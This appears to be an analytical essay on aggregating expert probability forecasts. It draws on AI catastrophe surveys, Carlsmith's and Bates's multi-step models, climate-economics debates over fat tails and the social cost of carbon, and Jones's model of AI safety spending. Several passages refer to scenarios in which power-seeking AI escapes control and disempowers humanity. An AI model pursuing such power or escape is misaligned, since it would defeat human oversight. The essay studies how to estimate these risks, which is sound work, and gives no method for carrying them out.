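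A conditional forecast also gives readers a condition to watch for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of performance. Once models reach those levels, policymakers who want the median estimate need the 1.5% figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying forecasts to such observable triggers, for example AI systems that can complete several-week software projects on their own.

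### A share of votes reported as a probability

Combining conditional forecasts requires a probability for each scenario. LEAP's first wave, in 2025, seemed to supply those probabilities. In their report on the panel, Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030. An accompanying post gave 28% for the slow scenario, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

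But the survey had asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the team corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose "rapid".

Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Their mean forecast for the share choosing it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. LEAP scored this question by squared error, under which the mean is the best answer, so they should report that figure. A second forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 26% of the panel will wrongly choose the rapid scenario, should also answer 26%, although they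 give the rapid scenario no chance.

The institute asked about the panel's verdict because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but forecasts of the verdict can still be scored. One of its researchers also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and the critics noted that the problem concerned only one question of 18. Those points are fair, but the correction can't show what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster said they had answered as if the question asked for a probability, and others probably did the same, so the 23% is likely a mixture of answers to two questions.

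The shares are a poor substitute for the missing probabilities. They came from a survey a year earlier, and they are averages, while the catastrophe forecasts are medians. With 28%, 49% and 23% as weights, LEAP's catastrophe forecasts for 2050 would imply a risk of about 1.2% in the moderate world, hardly more than in the slow one. Even with perfect weights, that result could still be wrong, because medians don't obey the law of total probability.

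### Medians that don't add up

Suppose three experts consider two scenarios, A and B, and all three think the scenarios equally likely. They give these chances of a catastrophe:

| | If A happens | If B happens | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expert 2 | 0% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Expert 3 | 9% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Mean | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Each expert's row satisfies the law, but the row of medians doesn't. Two of the three experts see a real danger and disagree about which world it lies in, but a reader who saw only the two conditional medians would conclude that the panel sees no danger in either.

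The error can also go the other way. If the experts' pairs of answers were (9%, 9%), (9%, 0%) and (0%, 9%), both conditional medians would be 9%, but the median overall forecast would be 4.5%. So we can't judge whether the experts were consistent by checking whether their published medians add up.

The means in the table add up because the experts agree on how likely the scenarios are. When they disagree, multiplying the average weight by the average conditional risk can also give the wrong overall mean. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress an 80% chance and catastrophe a 20% chance if it happens, while another gives 20% and 1%, and neither sees any risk without rapid progress. Their overall forecasts are 16% and 0.2%, with a mean of 8.1%. The average weight is 50% and the average conditional risk is 10.5%, but their product is only 5.25%. The product is too low because the expert who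 thinks rapid progress is more likely also thinks it is more dangerous. As with the risk register, the remedy is to calculate each expert's overall risk before averaging.

### Economists who agree until AI succeeds

Karger and colleagues asked directly for the probability of each scenario in their survey of AI's economic effects. Economists on average gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, only somewhat above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts.

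The forecasts change more when economists assume rapid progress. They expect growth of 3.5%. They also expect the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. The experts surveyed attribute about half of the fall in participation, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI.

These shifts are large but have historical precedents, so the overall forecast hides less here than it can with a catastrophe. The overall and rapid-scenario forecasts differ more in how much the economists agree. Their overall forecasts are fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario are more spread out. Karger and colleagues describe this as a consensus that masks uncertainty about what would happen if AI proved transformative.

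Two economists can reach the same overall growth forecast from very different beliefs. One might give rapid AI progress a 10% chance and expect it to bring 6% growth, while the other gives it a 40% chance and expects 3.1%. If both expect 2.1% growth without rapid progress, both will report an overall forecast of about 2.5%. A chart of those overall forecasts would hide that the two would disagree about almost any policy meant for a world with rapid progress.

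### Steps that share an unknown

Some forecasts multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps instead of adding up scenarios. In the best-known AI example, from 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps, all of which must happen for a catastrophe by 2070. The steps include that people will be able to build such systems, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that the unsafe ones could gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying his probabilities gave about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

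Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying average probabilities gives the wrong answer when the steps depend on the same unknown factor. Suppose each of two steps has a chance of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, which is correct if the two chances are unrelated.

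Suppose that the chances of two steps both depend on one unknown, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI. If control is easy, both chances are 10%, and if it is hard, both are 90%. If easy and hard are equally likely, the chance that both steps happen is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 41%. Multiplying the average chances, which are 50% each, gives only 25%. The difference is the covariance of the two chances, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. With six such steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, while accounting for the shared unknown gives 26.6%.

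A careful forecaster can still get 41% by multiplying. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, that is strong evidence that control is hard, and the probability of the hard case rises from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a chance of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, and half of 82% is 41%. People who answer six such questions in a row on a form could easily forget to update on the first step when they estimate the second.

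The steps in an AI scenario are probably related. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists dependence between steps among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggests that AI's capabilities at different steps are likely to be highly correlated. For example, a system that can find a weakness in a network is more likely to be able to exploit it.

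One response is to simulate the whole chain many times, drawing each uncertain value from a distribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of attack at three levels of AI capability. In almost every case, the distribution of total risk widens as the assumed capability rises, which means more risk in the tail. No single factor explains most of that uncertainty, so better information about one step would leave much of it unresolved. But simulations account for shared unknowns only if the modeller includes them.

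A shared unknown instead lowers the chance of catastrophe when any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. For each of 18 AI risks, the Delphi panel's average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 catastrophes happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe from their results, because they didn't ask the panel for that probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

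The choice between these two structures can largely determine the answer, because many people hesitate to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the true chance of each of six steps is 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but someone who writes 80% for each step will get 26%. If the forecaster instead lists six ways for a catastrophe to happen, reluctance to go near 0% inflates the estimated risk. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on another model of AI risk, discusses the philosophical limits of such "linear" models.

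### "Dissolving" the risk

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran a contest with prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, once advanced AI exists, at about 15%. Bates's entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a multi-step model and arrived at 1.6%.

The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems like it should contain many civilizations but shows no sign of any. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the puzzle arises from multiplying best guesses and ignoring how uncertain they are. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

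To apply this to AI, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's model:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
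| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of these averages is 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% that respondents gave on average when asked about the whole chain at once. The third step is included because the fund's question was about AI that escapes control, not AI that people misuse.

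Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. One low answer makes the product small, and high answers for other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. The headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulations. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks is 9.65%.

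That choice of average mattered for the contest because the fund regarded an estimate below 3% as a drastic change and one below 7% as a major one. Bates's results show that it also matters for anyone who wants to know the risk.

If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

The comparison with aliens fails here because an average number of civilizations can be huge even when the chance of finding any is modest, whereas the simulations of AI risk produce probabilities of a single yes-or-no event. The average of those probabilities over possible worlds is the probability of the event. Bates weakly prefers the geometric mean, which is a reasonable way to pool people's opinions. But Bates describes the simulated results as worlds "we live in", and averaging over worlds calls for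 the arithmetic mean, as it does with rival theories of AI.

Even 9.65% may be too low, because the simulation assumes that the steps are unrelated. It draws each answer from a random person, so it can combine one respondent's pessimism about building safe systems with another's optimism about containing unsafe ones. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the products gives about 17.3%. Some of that difference could come from chance in a sample of 42, or from people's general mood rather than a real link between the steps. But if the pessimists have a reason that applies to several steps, mixing their answers with other people's gives too little weight to the most dangerous scenarios.

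Bates's broader argument, that the distribution matters more than any average, is stronger than the headline. On this view, planners should find out whether the world is a dangerous one before choosing a strategy. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk of losing 100 units is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 46%. The overall risk is 10%, so a precaution that costs 5 units and prevents the loss is worth buying. If research first revealed which world is real, the planner would buy the precaution only in the dangerous one, and the expected cost would fall from 5 to 1.8 units. A planner who relied on the median world's 1% would never buy it and would have an expected loss of 10 units.

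## How climate economics treats unlikely disasters

Climate economists have argued for nearly two decades about whether a small chance of catastrophe should decide policy. The argument began with climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in the world's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. It added that it could not exclude values substantially above 4.5°C, and the economists disagreed about how much weight to give those values.

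### Why the range is longer on the hot side

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warming causes more warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees, and those lead to f² more, and so on, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which equals 1.2 / (1 − f). Roe and Baker (2007) used this formula in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* to explain why most published estimates of climate sensitivity have a long upper tail.

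| Feedback strength f | Eventual warming |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.2°C |
| 0.55 | 2.7°C |
| 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| 0.75 | 4.8°C |
| 0.85 | 8.0°C |

Equal steps in f produce larger steps in warming as f approaches 1. Setting f too low by 0.2 lowers the estimate of warming by 1.2°C, while setting it too high by 0.2 raises the estimate by 4.6°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore makes the uncertainty about warming skew towards high temperatures.

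Roe and Baker illustrate this with a bell curve for f that has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of what researchers had found by comparing climate models. The median warming is then 3.4°C and the 90% interval runs from 2.1°C to 8.8°C. About 12% of the probability lies above 6°C. (A sliver of it, about 0.4%, lies at f = 1 or more, where the formula implies runaway warming and no longer makes physical sense.)

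Better measurements of the feedbacks narrow the range of warming estimates less than one might expect. Suppose researchers halve the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10. The chance of warming above 8°C falls from 16% to 2%, but the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C stays at 18%, because that band gains as much probability from the extreme tail as it loses to lower temperatures. Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable research would not shrink the range much, and they did not expect the next IPCC report to differ much.

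Roe and Baker were right about the next report, which gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2013, but not about the one after it. The IPCC's latest assessment, from 2021, kept the best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C. It gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range, meaning a probability of at least 90%, whereas Roe and Baker's example had a 20% chance of exceeding 5°C. The IPCC narrowed the range by combining several kinds of evidence, including the warming already observed and the climates of the distant past. Both bear on the total response, so scientists did not have to rely only on measuring each feedback more precisely.

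### From an unknown spread to an infinite loss

Economists began debating these risks while the range of climate sensitivity estimates was still wide. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) took the 95th percentiles of 22 studies and found that they averaged 7°C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor f to allow for carbon that warming might release from thawing soils. Because sensitivity is proportional to 1/(1 − f), this small addition raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

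Weitzman argued that the crudeness was itself a reason for worry, and his "dismal theorem" makes this precise. Let C be people's consumption two centuries from now, net of climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, one more unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people who already have C, a value economists call marginal utility. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that is a tenth as rich. Weitzman uses expected marginal utility to measure how much people today should sacrifice to guarantee people in the future one extra unit.

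C can be written as e^Y, where Y is the growth in the logarithm of consumption, so marginal utility is e^(−ηY). If Y follows a bell curve whose mean μ and standard deviation s are both known, the expected marginal utility is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which can be large but is finite.

Suppose instead that nobody knows s and forecasters have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. They should average over all the bell curves that could have produced the data, weighting each by how plausible it is. The result is a mixture distribution, and the widest curves supply its far tail even though they have little weight. With a conventional choice of starting beliefs, the mixture is a Student t distribution. Its middle looks almost the same as a bell curve's, but its tail thins only as a power of the distance from the center.

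The theorem holds because harm rises faster than probability falls as the drop in Y gets larger. If Y follows a t distribution whose tail falls with the 11th power of the drop, doubling the drop from 10 to 20 makes the probability density about 2,000 times smaller, but it makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable. The product of density and value keeps growing with the drop, so the expected value is infinite. With a bell curve of standard deviation 1, the density would shrink by a factor of about 10^65 over the same distance, and the expected value would be finite. More data raise the power above 11, but no finite amount of data turns the t distribution back into a bell curve.

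A drop of 10 in the logarithm leaves people with about 1/22,000 of what they consume today, which nobody could survive. The infinity therefore comes from outcomes that have no economic meaning, and Weitzman doesn't take it literally. He puts a floor under consumption, at a level that depends on the value of civilization, measured by how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If that value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, roughly what studies find for an individual life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption and marginal utility there is about 10,000. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1% and marginal utility is about a million. The expected value is now finite, but it grows without limit as the value placed on civilization rises, and Weitzman thought we could at best hope to know that value to within about a factor of ten.

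### Conditions and bounds

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out two of those conditions.

One condition is that marginal utility has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. People don't treat small risks of their own deaths that way, and it's hard to see why governments should.

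The tail also has to be fat enough, since some fat tails still give a finite answer. If the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, expected marginal utility is finite whenever η is less than k + 1. To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus collected declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the periods. He estimated that this pattern of declines would give an infinite result only if η were at least about 4, twice the usual value. But the countries in these data had neighbours that could still trade and send aid, so a disaster that struck every country at once might have a different tail.

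Nordhaus also suggested capping climate sensitivity at about 12°C. He based the cap on Antarctic ice cores, which show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, so Nordhaus treated the result as an upper bound.

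Nordhaus's remaining objection was to how Weitzman pooled studies. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies, which is quantile averaging at a single percentile. If the studies are independent measurements of the same thing, the combined evidence is stronger than any one study and the combined tail should be much thinner. In Nordhaus's example, one estimate is based on ten observations and another on 10,000, and averaging their 95th percentiles gives an error margin more than 15 times too wide. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models rather than repeated measurements. He also wrote that even if Nordhaus's method cut the chance of more than 6.4°C from 5% to 2%, he would still find it disturbing.

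The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the temperature distribution might have a fat tail and asked what happens if the harm has a limit. He compared two distributions that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C by the end of the century. The thin-tailed one gives a 0.7% chance of exceeding 10°C and the fat-tailed one gives 4.1%. In his deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. He then assumed that marginal utility stops rising beyond some temperature. With η = 2, his formulas give these results:

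| Marginal utility stops rising at | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the harm levels off at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it gives more probability to warming of two to four degrees. This supports Pindyck's conclusion that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin doesn't settle how much to spend. The same table also supports Weitzman, because raising the limit from 10°C to 50°C triples the justified spending with the fat tail but hardly changes it with the thin one, and no observation can show where the limit should be.

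Weitzman's main answer to his critics was that an analyst can remove the infinity in his result by bounding utility, truncating the distribution or choosing different starting beliefs, but the new result depends heavily on which of these the analyst chose. He added that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own models, so if it gives unreasonable results in extreme cases, the models' advice might be unreasonable too. Weitzman took this as support for his side. He wanted economists to tell policymakers how much their results depend on guesses about extremes. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything on preventing climate change, or that economists should stop comparing costs and benefits.

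Nordhaus and Pindyck show convincingly that governments can't use the theorem to decide how much to spend. But neither offers a way to choose the cut-off, and Pindyck himself says that the possibility of an extreme outcome is central to climate policy. The economist Antony Millner later showed that limits on each person's utility may not be enough, because under some rules for adding up welfare across people, a catastrophe can still count as infinitely bad.

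### Harm functions that hide a tail

A forecast with a fat tail can still lead to reassuring advice if the assumed damage is mild. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives an example from Nordhaus's model, in which warming of 10°C reduces output by 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, it will be 55 times its present size without warming and 44 times with it, which is equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. With damage this small, almost any probability of 10°C looks unimportant. Weitzman notes that Nordhaus designed the damage function for small temperature changes and never meant it to be used for such large ones.

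The same article shows that the usual summaries can hide large differences in the temperature tail. Weitzman fits two curves, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed, to the upper half of the distribution for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, so their medians and 85th percentiles are identical. The chance of exceeding 6°C is 2% on the thin-tailed curve and 6% on the fat-tailed one. The chance of exceeding 10°C is less than one in a million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% on the fat-tailed one.

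Oceans take centuries to warm, and the highest climate sensitivities take the longest to have their full effect. *Climate Sensitivity: Should the Climate Tail Wag the Policy Dog?*, a later paper by Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman, argues that conclusions about the fat tail depend on how growth, warming and damage unfold together over time. A slow disaster leaves more time to learn and adapt. But Weitzman doubted that societies could rely on correcting course late, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

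### Asking for the tail directly

Pindyck came to think that the large economic models of climate change were a poor guide to extreme outcomes, and that openly asking experts for their opinions would be more honest. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019) describes his survey of people who had published on climate change and its effects, about 1,000 of whom replied. He asked for the probabilities of different levels of damage rather than a best estimate: how likely was it that, without new climate policies, warming would reduce world output in fifty years' time by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%? Respondents did not have to explain how the losses would come about. He also asked how far emissions would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20% or more.

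He fitted several distributions to the answers and divided the benefit of avoiding an extreme loss by the emissions cuts needed to avoid it. This gave a social cost of carbon (the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide) of $200 or more. When he removed outlying answers and kept only experts who were confident in their judgments, it fell to between $80 and $100. That is still well above the US government's central figure at the time, but the drop shows a familiar weakness of means, because a minority of very worried respondents accounted for much of the total. The survey avoids a problem with most AI surveys by covering several thresholds on one scale instead of a single catastrophe.

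The US government's figures also included the tail for more than a decade. From 2010, a working group of federal agencies estimated the social cost of carbon by running three economic models thousands of times. For climate sensitivity, it used Roe and Baker's distribution, adjusted to match the IPCC's 2007 range and cut off at 10°C. The group published an average for each of three discount rates, which determine how much future damage counts today. It also published the 95th percentile of the results at the middle discount rate, to represent higher-than-expected damage.

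| Year of emission | Average, middle discount rate | 95th percentile, same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (in 2007 dollars) | $21 | $65 |
| 2020 (in 2020 dollars) | $51 | $152 |

The first row comes from the group's original report and the second from its 2021 update. In both, the 95th percentile is about three times the average. An agency could use the higher number to check whether a regulation was still worthwhile in a bad case, without building its own model. But like a bank's Value at Risk, the number was a percentile, so it did not depend on how large the losses beyond it were. Cutting off climate sensitivity at 10°C also removed the outcomes that worried Weitzman.

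US policy has since dropped the 95th-percentile figure, in two stages. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency published new estimates of $120, $190 and $340 for a tonne emitted in 2020. These are averages at three lower discount rates, and the headline values no longer include a 95th percentile. The new central estimate of $190 was higher than the old 95th-percentile figure of $152, so dropping the percentile did not make the official estimates less cautious. Then, in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order, as he had in 2017. A White House memo that May told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it.

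### Is the worst case neglected?

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that climate science as a whole still paid too little attention to extremes. They wrote that researchers knew least about the levels of warming that would matter most, and that studies usually treat the effects of climate change one at a time, although a real catastrophe would probably involve several at once, such as crop failures that lead to war. They proposed a research programme on mass deaths, social collapse and extinction, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

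Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that science should neither understate nor overstate such risks. They argued that extreme scenarios were already overrepresented, because thousands of studies had used a very-high-emissions pathway that assumes a huge expansion of coal, which now looks implausible. Readers of those studies would get too pessimistic a view of where the world is heading.

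Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks were still plausible and neglected. The two sides were partly counting different things, and a field can exaggerate its typical forecast while neglecting its tail. A study that assumes very high emissions and calculates the effect on wheat yields is pessimistic about emissions, but it does not examine how a society might collapse. Severe warming also doesn't require extreme emissions. If climate sensitivity is 4.5°C rather than 3°C, the same emissions eventually cause about one and a half times as much warming. Burgess and his co-authors have a strong case about the emissions scenarios, but it doesn't show that anyone has studied the chains of events Kemp's group had in mind.

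### How much to spend against an AI catastrophe

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person (about $85,000). As a rough benchmark, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

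In Jones's full model, people trade off current consumption against their chance of surviving. The main case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

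Jones mentions the survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%, but he uses neither number in his main case. The last two rows of this table show the results of putting each number into his equation with everything else unchanged.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Best annual spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
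| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | about 33% |
| 16% | about 44% |

More than tripling the risk from 5% to 16% raises the best amount to spend by only a third. A society that spends 33% of its output has removed about 90% of the risk that money can remove, and each further sacrifice hurts more because people have less left. The choice between a median and a mean therefore matters less here than the gap between them suggests. It would matter far more at the bottom of the table, where the best amount drops to zero for risks below about 0.24%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, for which the best amount is about 5% of output.

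None of these survey answers exactly matches the input to the model. The researchers' 5% and 16% cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and have no deadline, while Jones's risk arrives within a decade. If half of the 16% falls after that decade, the right input is at most 8%.

The assumed effectiveness of spending matters as much as the assumed risk. If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the danger rather than half, the optimal amount in the main case would fall from 15.8% of output to 5.9%. Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones draws them at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of output across the draws and is zero in a third of them.

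Each draw in that average gives the best budget for someone who already knows how large the risk is and how well the money will work. A government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so it should average the benefits of spending across all the cases before choosing. With the horizon fixed at ten years and Jones's other ranges unchanged, this gives about 12%. The cases in which spending would save many lives pull the budget up, and those in which it would achieve nothing can't pull it below zero.

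The dismal theorem does not arise in Jones's model, because he treats extinction as a single event with a finite loss. But his results still depend on the value of civilization, the number that troubled Weitzman. When Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one, the value at stake triples and the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Counting many more generations would raise it further. Pindyck adds that climate change competes with pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other threats for the same money. A society willing to pay 10% of its output to avoid each of twelve possible catastrophes, considered alone, could not pay for all twelve. So no government could adopt a budget of 33% or 44% for AI alone without considering its other risks.

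The comparison between AI and climate change is weakest on the source of the probabilities. Climate researchers can derive the shape of the temperature tail from a formula, estimate the formula's feedback strength from models and observations, and check the result against ice cores and ancient climates. That work narrowed the IPCC's range between 2007 and 2021. There is no agreed equation linking AI capability to catastrophe and no earlier arrival of advanced AI to compare with, so Jones has to assume a range of risks. Estimating the economic damage from climate change is more like estimating AI risk. No economy has ever experienced 10°C of warming, and the 19% loss in Nordhaus's model was extrapolated from much smaller changes.

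## Whether small probabilities can be checked

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, such as the ones Jones had to assume.

The two Princeton computer scientists see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases, called a reference class, as car insurers do with accidents. Another is to use a trusted theory. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often huge asteroids hit the Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The third is to point to a good record on other forecasts.

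Extinction from AI has no reference class, since animal extinctions and the industrial revolution give no information about whether people will lose control of superhuman machines. There is also no accepted theory for estimating its probability, and forecasters who predict elections well may not predict extinction well. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the wide disagreement in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

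Some critics accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, a practice that Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends. They object to governments using such probabilities to justify restrictions, because governments owe reasons to the people they restrict. A ban on openly released AI models, for example, would immediately burden companies and users who might reasonably reject the guess behind it.

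Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, even apart from careless answers, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. That is plausible, but another of their arguments is weaker. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 1%, scoring rules reward reporting the mean, 0.4%. For a single yes-or-no event, the mean is the forecaster's probability, as it was in Bates's simulations, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, one in a million, may be closer to what we mean by a true belief.

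### Deciding without a number

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they favour policies that suit a range of possible risks. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is.

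Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has estimated it. To decide, the government only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.02%. Both of the tournament's medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, would justify the rule even if they were ten times too high. But if the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on which group was right.

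The mathematician Timothy Gowers faced a smaller decision of this kind when a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety invited him to join its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he accepted partly because he didn't know how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Nobody can check the 0.1% either, and if the true reduction were one in a million, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, because a large enough loss can make almost any tiny probability seem decisive.

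*AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also recommends building resilience against catastrophes, which makes sense only if outcomes much worse than the median are likely enough to be worth preparing for. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore made at least a rough judgment of how likely such outcomes are.

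### How many questions it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events, even from a long track record. Whether they are right depends on how many questions a judge can ask.

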